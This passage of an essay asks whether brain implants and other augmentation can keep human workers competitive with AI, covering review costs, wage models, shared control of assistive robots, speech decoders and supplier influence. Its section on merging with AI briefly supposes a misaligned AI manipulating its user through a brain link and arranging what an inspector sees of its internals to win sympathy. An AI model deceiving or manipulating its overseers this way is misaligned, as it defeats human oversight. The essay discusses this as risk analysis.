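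Checking only the answers most likely to be wrong can help more. Suppose the AI marks 150 of its 1,000 answers as doubtful, and these include 60 of its 100 errors. If the same reviewer, with no added skill, checks only those 150, they fix about 18 errors and spoil four or five correct answers. The team then gets a little over 91% right, compared with 90% for the AI alone. This depends on the AI roughly identifying which answers are likely to be wrong. The 2024 analysis found no significant benefit from simply showing people how confident the AI was, so the system may need to prevent reviewers from overriding the unmarked answers.

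A reviewer can also help by having information the AI lacks. An accountant who knows that a client is about to sell the business can correct a tax plan that was sensible given the figures the AI was given. Calling the client might help more here than being good at catching errors in general.

### What accuracy scores leave out

A defender of human-AI teams could reply that these experiments measure too little of what a job involves. Researchers usually choose the goal and the correct answer in advance, whereas at work someone has to decide what to aim for. People also know things about their colleagues and clients that nobody has written down, and they can be held responsible when a decision goes wrong. A team might therefore do the whole job better than the AI even if it scores lower on a test.

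This reply is strongest on aims, because even if a better AI can find a faster route for a new road, people still have to decide how much a shorter journey is worth compared with a quiet neighbourhood. The comment that proposed the $1,000 test concedes that people who state their preferences and give feedback would remain valuable even in the AI period. But customers already tell firms what they want, usually without being paid. People could therefore keep influencing the work by supplying its aims without many of them being employed to do so.

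Local knowledge can support a job for longer, because it keeps changing and much of it comes from talking to people. This advantage shrinks as firms record more of what happens and give AI systems access to the records. A nurse who notices that a patient seems unusually quiet has an advantage over software that has only the chart, but a smaller one over software that also has a camera and months of recordings.

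Accountability can be a reason to keep a person involved even if their presence lowers accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) accept that legal, ethical or safety reasons may rule out full automation. The relevant comparison is then between a person with AI and a person without it, and the person with AI usually does better. A hospital may need a doctor whom patients can question and a regulator can discipline. But if the doctor approves whatever the AI recommends, the hospital has someone to blame but little control over the decision.

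A rule requiring a human to sign off on an AI's work would protect jobs for as long as lawmakers kept it. But it would give employers a reason to prefer an augmented person only if augmentation made that person better at spotting the AI's mistakes.

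## Whether an augmented worker can compete with AI on cost

An employer that can buy AI work has a financial reason to also hire a person only if the person adds more value than they cost. That cost includes wages, any augmentation the employer pays for, and the delay while the AI's work waits for a human. Augmentation could justify hiring someone by making them faster or more accurate. But if the AI were better or cheaper a year later, the same person might no longer be worth the cost, even if they worked just as well.

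### When checking an AI's work pays

Suppose an AI does a job with a 2% chance of making a mistake that costs $1,000. Mistakes then cost the employer an average of $20 per job, and a reviewer who halves that chance saves $10. If the reviewer earns $60 an hour and takes 30 minutes, the review costs $30, which is more than it saves.

If augmentation makes the reviewer four times as fast and no less accurate, the review costs $7.50 and the employer gains $2.50. If a better AI then cuts the chance of a mistake to 1%, the review saves only $5, which is less than it costs. Delay can have the same effect. If each job waits two hours for the reviewer and each hour of waiting costs the employer $2, the total cost of the review is $11.50, more than the $10 it saves when the AI errs 2% of the time.

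People remain competitive for longer where mistakes are expensive. If a mistake costs $10,000, a review that cuts the risk from 1% to 0.5% saves $50 on average, so even the ordinary reviewer is worth $30. The table shows how low the AI's error rate can fall before a review is no longer worth its cost. It leaves out delay and the price of the augmentation.

| Cost of a mistake | Ordinary reviewer, $30 a review | Augmented reviewer, $7.50 a review |
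|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 6% | 1.5% |
| $10,000 | 0.6% | 0.15% |
| $100,000 | 0.06% | 0.015% |

In every row of the table, the fourfold gain in speed keeps the reviewer worth hiring through two more halvings of the AI's error rate. Moving to work where mistakes cost ten times as much keeps the reviewer worth hiring through 3.3 more, so a worker may gain more from changing what they check than from a large augmentation. The table assumes that the reviewer can always halve the error rate, which becomes harder as mistakes get rarer.

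The reviewer could also accept lower pay. If each review saves $10 and the reviewer does eight an hour, the work is worth up to $80 an hour. That falls to $40 if the AI's error rate drops from 2% to 1%, and to $10 if it drops to 0.25%. An augmented worker might therefore keep their job but have a lower standard of living.

### When people hold up the work

A human step also limits how fast a whole project can go. Suppose a project takes ten hours, of which one is checking that only a person can do. Even if AI finishes the other nine hours of work instantly, the project still takes an hour, so it can't run more than ten times faster. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law:

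speed-up = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ s)

Here h is the share of the original time that the human step takes, and s is how many times faster AI does the rest. If h is 0.1 and s is 100, the project runs 9.2 times faster. If augmentation makes the human reviewer four times as fast, the project runs 29 times faster, and with no reviewer it runs 111 times faster. Augmentation is most valuable when people are holding up the work, but that is also when an employer gains most by removing them.

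*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company where this happened. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling each engineer's completed pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which a colleague usually reviews before it takes effect. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, along with records of when each of 802 developers used AI. They compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and accounted for other trends by comparing it with the output of colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed in the same months.

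Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5, but the exact effect is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt it. Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

The company coped mainly by automating review. The share of pull requests that people reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers also commented on fewer pull requests, down from about 39% to 21%. Even so, pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer than others to get from the first human review to completion.

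The company brought in AI reviewers within months, and developers did not reverse a larger share of changes afterward. Reversals are a crude measure that misses many defects, and He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality but couldn't rule out a hidden one. Human reviewers augmented to work twice as fast could also have handled the doubled load, but a manager with these figures would still have had little reason to pay for them.

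Academic publishing may be heading the same way. In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) argues that one author can now generate more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a conference subcommittee can read in a reviewing cycle, and expects AI eventually to both write and review papers. Journals could limit submissions instead, but a firm with competitors would find it harder to limit its output. Human review may also get slower as AI improves. niplav expects AI systems to use increasingly alien concepts, which someone would have to translate before a person could check the work.

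### What AI work costs

*TreasuryQA Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on an archive of scanned financial records. An attempt cost an average of $0.62 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, $1.56 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and $2.45 with Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and took about 7 to 18 minutes. At $60 an hour, the same amounts would pay for between 37 seconds and two and a half minutes of a person's time. A correct answer costs more than an attempt because some attempts fail. Costs are also hard to predict. AI companies charge by the token, a short piece of text, and *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) reports that the number of tokens coding agents use varies widely between tasks and even between repeated runs of the same task.

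Tokens are getting cheaper. Fortune (2026), citing the spending platform Ramp, reported in September that American businesses were paying 68 cents per million tokens, down from $1.15 in March. Part of that fall probably came from businesses switching to less capable models. Cheaper tokens don't necessarily make work cheaper, because newer models often use more of them. Fortune (2026) reported in June that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025, even though the price of a token had fallen by more than 90% since 2023.

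There is a dispute about whether the cost of a finished task is falling. The best evidence that it is comes from *The Price of Progress*, in which Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running models on tests of science, mathematics and programming, counting every token used. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. The newsletter The Signal (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its GPT-5.6 models cut the cost of each completed task on the Terminal-Bench 2.1 test by 82%. It also describes an AlphaSense study of 246 tasks, in which expensive American models finished complex work for less money than cheap Chinese ones because they needed fewer steps. Both reports are second-hand, and OpenAI was describing its own product.

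Actual business spending suggests the opposite. At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on the coding tool Claude Code rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or from roughly $1.60 to $19 per pull request. The true increase was probably smaller, because the July figure excludes spending on a second tool that the company later dropped. Gundlach and colleagues likewise found that running the most capable models became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year.

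Both sides can be right, because the price of a fixed piece of work is falling while businesses spend more to have newer models attempt harder or larger work. For example, the typical pull request at that company grew from 35 lines to 61. A worker whose tasks stay the same has to compete with the falling price. Doing difficult tasks doesn't protect the worker much, since Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching the highest range of scores on a hard science test fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest.

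If the price of matching someone's work with AI falls five- to tenfold a year, augmentation that quadruples their output keeps them competitive for seven to ten months. Some of that price fall came from competition and cheaper hardware. Better algorithms alone cut prices about threefold a year, and at that rate the gain would last 15 months. Prices may fall more slowly for real jobs than for tests, because an employer also has to pay to set the AI up and correct it.

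### What an implant would cost

Healthy workers can't yet buy a brain implant, so there is no market price. The employer or worker would have to pay for the device, the operation, follow-up care, technical support and eventual replacement, as well as time off work. Suppose, for illustration, that all this came to $100,000 for an implant that lasted ten years. Spread over 2,000 working hours a year, the implant would cost $5 an hour.

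For the augmented reviewer, that adds 63 cents to each review and brings the total to about $8.13, still less than the $10 it saves. If the implant lasted only two years, it would add about $3.13, and each review would cost about $10.63, more than it saves. Durability therefore matters at least as much as the purchase price, and many of today's implants fail after the first year.

The bigger problem is that no implant makes healthy people four times as fast. In the earlier example, an implant that made typing to an AI instantaneous cut the time per request by 17%. For a worker who costs $120,000 a year, that would be worth about $25,000, more than the implant's $10,000 cost. But most people can dictate instead of typing. If the worker types 60 words a minute and could dictate at 160, the implant's advantage over dictation would be only about 8%, or a little over $9,000 a year. That is less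 than the implant costs, so the employer would do better to have the worker dictate.

An employer would also have to consider that the operation could go wrong, or that the worker could leave and take the investment with them. Erler and Müller add that a device could malfunction or be hacked and harm other people. They want manufacturers to be liable when the user is clearly not to blame, which might reduce the employer's risk but would probably raise the device's price.

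Headsets that record brain activity through the scalp would be cheaper. Erler and Müller describe wide interest in using them to monitor employees, for example to adjust the room temperature to help them work efficiently. They also report doubts about how reliably current headsets measure attention. A small productivity gain would cover the price of a headset but would not keep a worker ahead of AI for long.

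### Comparative advantage and the limit on wages

Some economic arguments for optimism rest on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain by specialising in the work for which each gives up least, even if one is better at everything. *AGI will not make labor worthless* points out that a skilled person working on an assembly line can't teach at a university at the same time, and argues that AI systems as capable as people would face similar constraints.

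Suppose an hour of computing costs $5 and lets an AI draft 20 contracts or answer 200 letters. A person can draft one contract or answer 20 letters in an hour. The AI gives up one contract for every 10 letters it answers, whereas the person gives up one for every 20. The person should therefore answer letters, even though the AI answers them ten times as fast. Each hour the person works frees six minutes of computing, worth 50 cents, so no employer would pay more than 50 cents an hour. An implant that let the person answer four times as many letters would raise that limit to $2.

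Comparative advantage guarantees a gain from trade but not a liveable wage. *On comparative advantage and AGI* makes the same point with horses, which people still keep for pleasure but in far smaller numbers than they did before cars.

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, guesses that there is a one-in-three chance of such a collapse within 20 years and a two-in-three chance within 100. He reasons that AI able to do any job would be like an enormous increase in the supply of workers. In a standard model of the economy:

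wage ∝ A × L^(a − 1) × K^b

A is the level of technology, L is labour, including AI, and K is capital, meaning buildings and machines. The exponents a and b describe how strongly output depends on labour and on capital. If a is 0.6 and b is 0.4, ten times as much labour cuts wages by 60%, and ten times as much capital restores them. If output also depends on a fixed supply of land, so that b is only 0.3, wages still fall by about 21% when labour and capital both grow tenfold.

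Better technology raises wages, and Barnett thinks AI could speed up innovation enough to keep them high for many years. He expects wages to fall eventually because innovation has physical limits. People could then live on income other than wages.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, derives a limit on wages from the cost of computing. He assumes that AI will become able to do all valuable work if it has enough computing power, and that the supply of computing power will keep growing. A person's work then has value because it frees computing power for something else:

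highest wage = value of a unit of computing power × units needed to replicate the person's work

Any job that employers still left to people would pay less than this limit, because otherwise it would be worth automating. Restrepo doesn't discuss augmentation, but the equation shows how it could help. If a worker does four times as much, replacing them takes four times as much computing power, and the limit on their wage rises fourfold. The gain disappears if better software then cuts the computing power needed by three quarters. It would last only if AI software stopped improving, which Restrepo assumes will happen in the long run.

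A limit on wages need not make workers poor. Restrepo calculates that workers as a group would earn more than before such AI existed, provided that computing power and human skill were the only scarce resources, because they could otherwise set up a separate economy without AI and earn what they had before. That argument fails if the separate economy needs land or energy and the owners of AI systems can outbid workers for it, which is close to what Barnett fears. Even if workers earned more, their share of total income would approach zero as computing power grew.

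*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models how wages change as machines take over more tasks. It ranks tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them, and assumes that firms automate the tasks that need the least first. In the model, automation raises wages at first, because the economy becomes more productive and still needs people for the remaining tasks. Later, it displaces so many workers that wages fall, unless investment in new capital keeps up. If there are always enough tasks that machines can't do, wages can rise forever. In simulations where AI can do every task within five or twenty years, wages collapse as that point approaches.

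One of Korinek and Suh's simulations is more promising for augmentation. Wages collapse after a burst of automation, but many hard tasks remain for people, and wages recover once investment catches up. Augmentation that kept people employable for a few years could help them through such a slump. But when Korinek and Suh let workers have different skills, a shrinking group of stars can earn more and more while most people's labour loses its value. Augmented workers might join that group without helping anyone else.

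### Why employers might still need people

People might keep finding new kinds of work. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* observes that new tasks for people seem to have appeared faster than machines took over old ones. Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs mostly recombine basic mental tasks that people could already do. For example, writing instructions for AI was a new job, but it consists of deciding what one wants, reading the result and judging whether to try again. An AI that could do all three could do the job.

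A shortage of chips or electricity could preserve more of today's jobs, because firms would save AI for its most valuable uses. Restrepo finds that wages would then adjust gradually. If computing power were plentiful, firms would automate a job as soon as the software was good enough, and pay could drop suddenly. Augmentation would be a safer investment if wages adjusted gradually, because workers would have more time to earn back its cost.

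Physical work may also last longer than office work. Some things that people do easily, such as walking over uneven ground, take machines a lot of computation. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds this difference to Restrepo's model and finds that physical jobs could preserve a share of income for workers even if AI did all the mental work. But cognitive enhancement would be of limited use to a roofer, whose employer would mainly be paying for physical skill.

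Customers may prefer a person for some services. Korinek and Suh give priests and judges as examples of "nostalgic jobs", which society could reserve for people, and find that enough such jobs could keep wages growing even when AI could do everything. Restrepo doubts that patients would insist on a human therapist if an AI were always available and knew them perfectly, but thinks live performance and hospitality might remain human. Speed matters little in this kind of work, because a therapist who saw four times as many patients would give each of them less of the attention they came for.

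If the law required a person to sign off on an AI's work, an employer would want the fastest reviewer the law allowed. Reviewers four times as fast would be cheaper per decision, but the employer would need only a quarter as many for the same work. If the work grew 3.1 times, as it did at the software company, the employer would still need about 22% fewer reviewers.

### Which jobs augmentation could prolong

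Augmentation has the best chance of prolonging jobs where mistakes are expensive, people still catch many of them, and the person's time is a large part of the cost. Checking bridge designs or radiotherapy plans might qualify. The augmentation would have to speed up the checking, and nobody has shown that any current drug or device does this for healthy experts.

Suppose an AI makes mistakes in 2% of jobs today and this rate halves every year. If a mistake costs $1,000, the ordinary reviewer is already too expensive, but one who works four times as fast would be worth hiring for about five months. If a mistake costs $100,000, the ordinary reviewer would be worth hiring for about five years and the faster one for about seven. If the error rate halved every six months instead, these periods would be half as long.

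In the $100,000 case, most of the seven years comes from the high cost of mistakes, and augmentation adds only the last two. The seven years run from late 2026 to late 2033. American regulators are unlikely to approve Neuralink's implant, even for patients, before about 2030. To help this reviewer, an implant for healthy workers would have to follow within about three years and quadruple their speed.

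## Who controls a closely coupled human-AI system

An employer might keep paying a person to work with an AI even if the AI made almost all the choices. The person would still earn a wage but would lose the influence that augmentation is supposed to protect. This can be hard to detect by watching them work, because when the person and the AI agree, the result looks the same whichever of them made the choice.

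### A test for control

One way to find out who controls the system is to change one side at a time and see whether the outcome follows. In one test, the person wants something different while the AI stays the same. In the other, developers train the AI to do something different while the person's wishes stay the same. The person has control to the extent that the outcome follows their wishes. If the outcome follows both sides, they share control.

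Suppose a manager has to hire one of 100 applicants, and she picks from three that an AI has shortlisted. If her priorities changed but the shortlist didn't, she could only switch between those three, whereas if the developers retrained the AI, all three might be different people. Choosing one applicant out of 100 takes about 6.6 bits of information, and the shortlist accounts for about 5 of them.

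Even so, the AI may not have most of the control. If the manager asked for people with nursing experience and the AI shortlisted on that basis, a good part of those 5 bits came from her request.

### Shared control of cursors and robotic arms

Engineers have studied this most closely in devices for people with paralysis. A robotic arm has many joints, and commands from the brain are noisy, so an AI often helps to guide the movement. Shared control combines the person's command and the AI's command into one action. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, give the usual formula:

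action = (1 − a) × human command + a × AI command

Here a is the AI's share of control, from 0 (the person steers alone) to 1 (the AI steers alone). If a is 0.8, the person steers fully left (−1) and the AI steers fully right (+1), the action is 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × (+1) = 0.6, so the arm moves right.

The test for control measures each side's influence by how much the action would change if only that side switched direction. If the person switched from left to right, the action would change from 0.6 to 1.0, a difference of 0.4. If the AI switched from right to left, it would change from 0.6 to −1.0, a difference of 1.6, so the AI has four times as much influence over the movement. When both push at full strength in opposite directions, the person prevails only if a is below 0.5.

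Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, cap the AI's share at exactly 0.8, so that "the human always has some control". The worked example shows how little that could mean if the share stayed at the cap. In their system it doesn't, because the AI's share depends on how confident it is about what the person wants to reach:

confidence = 0.3 × agreement + 0.7 × closeness

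Agreement runs from −1 (the person is pushing directly away from the object) to 1 (directly towards it). Closeness rises towards 1 as the robotic hand approaches the object. If the hand has almost arrived and the person is still pushing towards the object at full strength, confidence is about 1.0. If the person pulls away, confidence falls to about 0.4, and the AI's share of control falls with it. The person can therefore regain some control by resisting, which the fixed formula doesn't allow.

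An AI can also take control away from a person by misunderstanding what they might want. In a test with 18 people, Belsare and colleagues compared their system with one that used a prepared list of possible goals. When the list was wrong or incomplete, users performed worse and became very frustrated. Their system finds possible goals with a camera, but it still assumes that the user wants to pick something up or put it down. Someone who wanted to wave the arm at a friend might feel it drift towards the nearest object.

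Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), tried a similar arrangement with a BCI that needs no surgery. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes the study, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Three of the four participants had no motor impairment, and the fourth was paralysed from the waist down. They wore caps that recorded brain activity through the scalp, while an AI "co-pilot" with a camera inferred what they were trying to do. In one task they moved a cursor to eight targets and held it on each for half a second. In the other they used a robotic arm to move four blocks to set positions.

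All four were significantly faster with the AI. The paralysed participant moved the blocks in about six and a half minutes with its help and couldn't finish without it. In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025), Eduardo Fernández, a bioengineer who declared no conflict of interest, says that participant's cursor control improved almost fourfold and that the AI helps without taking control away from the user. He also cautions that the study had only one patient and no control group, and that the tasks did not resemble daily life.

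Fernández is probably right about control in this case. The paralysed participant could get the blocks where he wanted them only with the AI's help, so he gained control over the result even as he gave up some control over the movement. But the researchers chose the targets and the positions of the blocks, which makes a user's goal fairly easy to guess. A harder test would let participants choose their own goals, keep them secret and change them halfway through.

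A professional's goals are usually much more open than a choice among eight targets on a screen. A lawyer drafting a contract may not know what she wants until she has seen a draft. An AI that guesses her goal early could settle it before she has formed a view.

### Feeling in control

People's impressions are an unreliable guide to who is in control. Collier and colleagues had 24 people use a joystick to guide a robotic arm to a can, with the AI's share of control set at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Participants rated how closely the arm's movement matched what they intended. As the AI's share rose, the arm took a more direct path and people felt less in control. People tended to feel more in control when the path was longer (correlation 0.52).

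Even when the AI's share was 1, the arm generally moved only while the participant pushed the joystick. Participants could still stop the arm, but they couldn't choose its direction. They felt a loss of control over the movement, even though the arm went to the can they wanted to reach.

People also make the opposite mistake. Collier and colleagues cite an experiment by Inoue and colleagues (2017) in which people credited themselves with improvements that came from automated assistance, even though they knew about the assistance. A worker in a successful human-AI team could likewise overestimate their own contribution.

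Many users want to keep control even when it makes them slower. In a three-week study that Collier and colleagues describe, people with spinal cord injuries used a robotic arm either manually or fully automatically. The automatic mode took much less effort, but people who steered manually were more satisfied on average. *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* notes that users preferred more control, although a highly automated system can outperform direct control by brain signals. Designers therefore look for a compromise. According to *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025), too little automation overworks users and too much can erode their sense of control.

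A patient using the system at home can choose to work more slowly and keep more control, but an employee often can't, because the employer pays for finished work and doesn't share the employee's wish to stay in control. If giving the AI more control produces more work per hour, competition will push employers to do so.

Interviews with people who have implants are rare. *The Ethics of Thinking with Machines* (Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues, 2023) describes a study by Gilbert and colleagues (2019) of six people with epilepsy, whose implants estimated how likely they were to have a seizure. One patient, who said of the device that "it became me", felt more confident and could bake and bathe safely. This patient probably did gain control, because the implant only gave a forecast and the patient decided what to do about it.

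Lyreskog and colleagues contrast this with a Dutch patient who received deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease. The patient became manic and reckless with the stimulator on, but was disabled and depressed with it off. This case is a problem for the test for control because the device changed what the patient wanted. If a machine produces a person's wishes, an outcome can follow those wishes perfectly and still be caused by the machine.

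An AI could cause the same difficulty without any obvious change of mood. People often explain their choices only after making them. Lyreskog and colleagues worry that an AI that learned how someone justifies decisions could supply both a choice and a reason the person would accept as their own. They ask whether users might be "gaslighted" by their own devices. Nobody has shown this happening with an implant, but to test for control, researchers would need to record what people wanted before the AI became involved, or compare their decisions during long periods with and without it.

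### Whose words a speech decoder produces

Speech implants raise the question of control in a practical form, because they use a language model to turn uncertain brain signals into likely sentences. In simplified form, the decoder ranks sentences like this:

score = match with the brain signals × likelihood in ordinary language

Suppose someone tries to say "I want to leave", and the signals favour "leave" over "live" by 60% to 40%. If the language model assigns "live" four times the probability of "leave" in that sentence, the combined scores are 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for "leave" and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 for "live", so the device says "I want to live". If the signals had favoured "leave" by 95% to 5%, the scores would have been 0.19 and 0.04, and the device would have correctly said "I want to leave".

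When the signals are weak, replacing the language model could change the sentence even if the person's intention stayed the same. The user also has the least control over surprising statements, because the language model assigns them low probability. This matters more when someone disagrees with their doctor or changes their will than when they ask for a glass of water.

A fluent decoded sentence doesn't show how much of it came from the brain. In *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, a survey whose authors include employees of the company Uploading Inc, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026) point out that a system may have picked a phrase from a list, transcribed the person's exact words or reconstructed the rough meaning. They argue that each of these claims needs its own test. Researchers could also give the decoder recordings from moments when the person wasn't trying to speak. If it still produced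 plausible sentences, the language model would be supplying too much of the text.

The longest record of home use comes from Casey Harrell, the man with ALS who uses the UC Davis implant. In *Living life through a brain-computer interface* (Springer Nature Communities), he says he was elated when the speech decoder worked in the first research session, but that he also needed to control a mouse before he could work independently.

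Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, list the changes they made to the participant's system. At first he couldn't correct a sentence. About seven months after the operation, they let him choose among the five most likely sentences, and later he could replace, insert or delete single words. They also gave him an on-screen keyboard for text the decoder handles badly, such as web addresses. Most of these changes give him more control by letting him overrule the language model.

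Some changes work in the other direction. About a year after the operation, Card and colleagues began feeding his recent sentences into the language model to help it choose words that fit the conversation. This probably improves accuracy on average, but it could reduce accuracy when he abruptly changes the subject. They also added a filter for bad words. He may well want one, but if a user can't switch such a filter off, whoever writes the list decides what that user can say.

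Harrell told Card and colleagues that when he opens the correction screen, he can almost always fix a word or two, but gets the whole sentence right only about 30–40% of the time. He finds the decoder does worse on sentences of three words or fewer, which give it less context. He thinks most of his completely wrong sentences come from trying to get one exact word.

A reasonable standard is that a sentence belongs to the user if it would have been different had they meant something else, and they could have rejected it before anyone acted on it. The ability to reject it is not enough. Suppose a healthy person's AI drafts a 100-word email by guessing what they want, and they approve it by thought. At one bit per character, the email contains about 500 bits, and the approval supplies at most one. The email may still be exactly what the person wanted if the AI knows them well, but someone who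 can only approve or reject drafts can't request an email the AI didn't draft.

### AI as a new layer of the brain

Some advocates think this conflict disappears once the AI is part of the person. According to niplav, the most thorough argument that BCIs could help keep AI in line with human wishes is Tim Urban's 2017 essay on Neuralink, which compares AI to a new layer of the brain. The limbic system, a group of older brain structures, is involved in drives such as hunger and fear. The cortex is much better at reasoning, yet much of what it does, such as planning a meal, serves those drives. An AI layer might serve the whole person in the same way.

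niplav replies that the comparison breaks down because the limbic system and the cortex aren't two optimisers of unequal intelligence with different goals. They evolved together in one body, and neither can leave. An AI can run on other hardware, work for other people and carry on after someone disconnects it. Even in the brain, the more capable part doesn't always serve the older one, as anyone on a diet knows. The comparison does show that a cleverer system can serve a simpler one. It doesn't show that connecting the two produces this loyalty, which in an AI would have to come from its training.

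If the training went wrong, the connection could make things worse, because an AI with different goals might steer a person who could overrule it instead of getting rid of them. niplav notes that people have long practice resisting manipulation through speech, but the brain did not evolve to withstand interference with its neurons. A device that can write to the brain would therefore give such an AI a new way to influence its user. Limiting what the device could write would reduce the danger but also make the link less useful.

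A device that only reads from the brain avoids this risk, though the AI could still learn a lot about the user's psychology. An ordinary screen isn't completely safe either. niplav imagines someone inspecting an AI system's internals for signs of bad intentions, while the system arranges what they see to win their sympathy. These arguments concern capable AI systems with goals of their own. They don't apply to a program that only turns brain signals into cursor movements, because it is much too limited.

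A close link might also help people supervise an AI. niplav suggests that someone with a BCI could follow an AI's reasoning as it happened and notice when it went wrong. But if people take in ideas at roughly 10 bits per second, they could follow only a summary of what a fast AI was doing, and another program would have to write it. The supervisor would then have to trust that the summary wasn't misleading.

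Advocates can reply that none of this applies to an AI that wants what its user wants. niplav agrees, but calls that case trivial, because someone must already have solved the problem that merging was supposed to solve. Advocates' strongest remaining argument is that an AI might be willing to help but unsure what people want, and brain recordings might teach it faster than questions could. That is plausible, but the same recordings would help an ill-intentioned AI, or its owner, predict and persuade the user.

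A commenter on niplav's essay proposes avoiding the conflict by connecting human brains to one another and using narrow AI systems only to translate between them. No machine in the group would then have goals of its own. But the people in it would still disagree, and someone would have to decide whose wishes prevailed.

### The supplier's share of control

The company that makes the device or the AI can also steer the result. Researchers can test whether it does by changing what earns the company money while keeping the user's wishes the same. For example, an AI asked for the cheapest flight to Rome might start recommending a more expensive one after the company signs an advertising deal with an airline. The company has then taken some control from the user, even though the AI is working as its developers intended.

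A supplier can increase the AI's share of control through an update. The experiment by Collier and colleagues suggests that small changes could escape notice. When the AI's share differed by 10 percentage points between two attempts, most participants thought the attempts were the same. Five such steps would take the AI's share from 30% to 80% and the person's from 70% to 20%. Participants made their comparisons within minutes, and a change spread over months would probably be harder to detect. Most participants noticed larger differences, so a sudden change would be riskier for the supplier.

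A supplier can influence users through default settings, without deceiving them. In a second part of the experiment, participants could adjust the AI's share with a dial that started at 0.5. In two-thirds of the 192 trials, they never changed the share during the task, and in just over half, the average share stayed at or near 0.5. Collier and colleagues suspect that the starting value influenced people and that using the dial took too much attention. If a company set the starting value at 0.8, many customers might leave it there.

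Software can also change without anyone deciding to change it. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* describes adaptive brain stimulators that keep learning after surgery and could gradually drift from the behaviour doctors approved. Neither the patient nor the doctor could inspect the network to find out why it made a decision. Devices that receive wireless updates are also vulnerable to hackers, who might steal recordings or alter the stimulation.

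Neural data are also valuable. The essay draws on Shoshana Zuboff's account of how internet companies collected data to improve their services, then used the data to predict people's behavior and finally to influence it. Neural data could follow the same path, collected first for clinical use, then for consumer research, and eventually as a condition of employment or insurance. An employer with access to recordings might detect that a worker was losing concentration before the worker noticed.

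Brain stimulation could in theory give a supplier influence that users would never notice. Lyreskog and colleagues imagine an AI that uses it to shift someone's political attitudes or taste in products without their knowledge. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* points out that adaptive stimulation for depression already acts on brain circuits involved in mood, and claims that no practical obstacle separates this from "nudging". That claim seems too strong, because lifting someone's mood is very different from making them prefer one airline. But mood affects how people spend, take risks and judge others, so a supplier could benefit from even fairly crude control over it.

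Users of ordinary software can switch to a rival after a bad update. Someone with an implant may need another operation to switch, and by then their job may depend on the device. The supplier could raise the subscription price, or offer a cheaper version with advertising, and expect most users to stay. This prediction is based on how other software is sold, and it may prove wrong if BCI makers adopt common standards that let one company's software run on another's hardware. OpenAI's partnership with Merge Labs points towards closer ties between interface makers and AI makers.

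### What the law protects

In 2021 Chile became the first country to protect brain activity and the information derived from it at national level, by amending Article 19 of its constitution. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* treats the amendment as a model for laws that limit how much neural data companies may collect.

Data protection covers only part of the problem. A law that stopped a supplier from selling recordings might not stop it from changing how much of a movement the AI controls, or which words a decoder is more likely to produce. Rules for medical devices come closer to covering such changes. According to the same essay, the FDA requires manufacturers to specify which parts of a learning algorithm may update themselves and which need new authorisation. The European Union's AI Act classes AI that interfaces with the body as high-risk, and so requires data governance and human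 oversight. But medical rules may not cover an AI model that runs on someone else's servers and only receives commands from an implant.

The essay proposes several stronger protections. A stimulator could adjust itself only within limits a regulator had approved, and doctors could restore any earlier version of its software. Independent trustees could hold recordings on patients' behalf, so that no manufacturer owned them. The implant, or a unit worn close to it, could decode brain signals itself and send out only the resulting commands. An eavesdropper would then learn which word the user had chosen but not what else the brain was doing, although the manufacturer would still write the decoder.

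Another proposal would let commercial devices read only from the parts of the brain that control movement, unless the user consented to more. Speech implants already work this way, picking up commands to the muscles rather than private thoughts. Some evidence suggests that people can also resist decoders that read from other areas. When Tang and colleagues (2023) decoded language from brain scans, participants could disrupt the decoding by deliberately thinking about something else.

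This rule would suit patients better than advocates of augmentation. A device that responded to thoughts before users had put them into words would probably have to read from the areas the rule protects. Healthy users would therefore have to give up some privacy to get the most promising benefit of an implant. Their consent would mean little if an employer made it a condition of the job.

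## Whether a heavily augmented person is still human in the sense that matters

If an implant made most of someone's decisions, people might disagree about whether that person was still human because they meant different things by "human". They might mean that the person belongs to the human species, is the same individual as before the implant, still cares about the same things and people, or has the same moral standing as everyone else.

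Species membership has the least to do with keeping people relevant. Someone with an implant still has human parents and human DNA, even if the implant does nearly all of their thinking. An emulated person wouldn't belong to the species, because they would have no living body, but they might remember a human life and still love their family. Biology would matter mainly where the law grants rights only to human beings.

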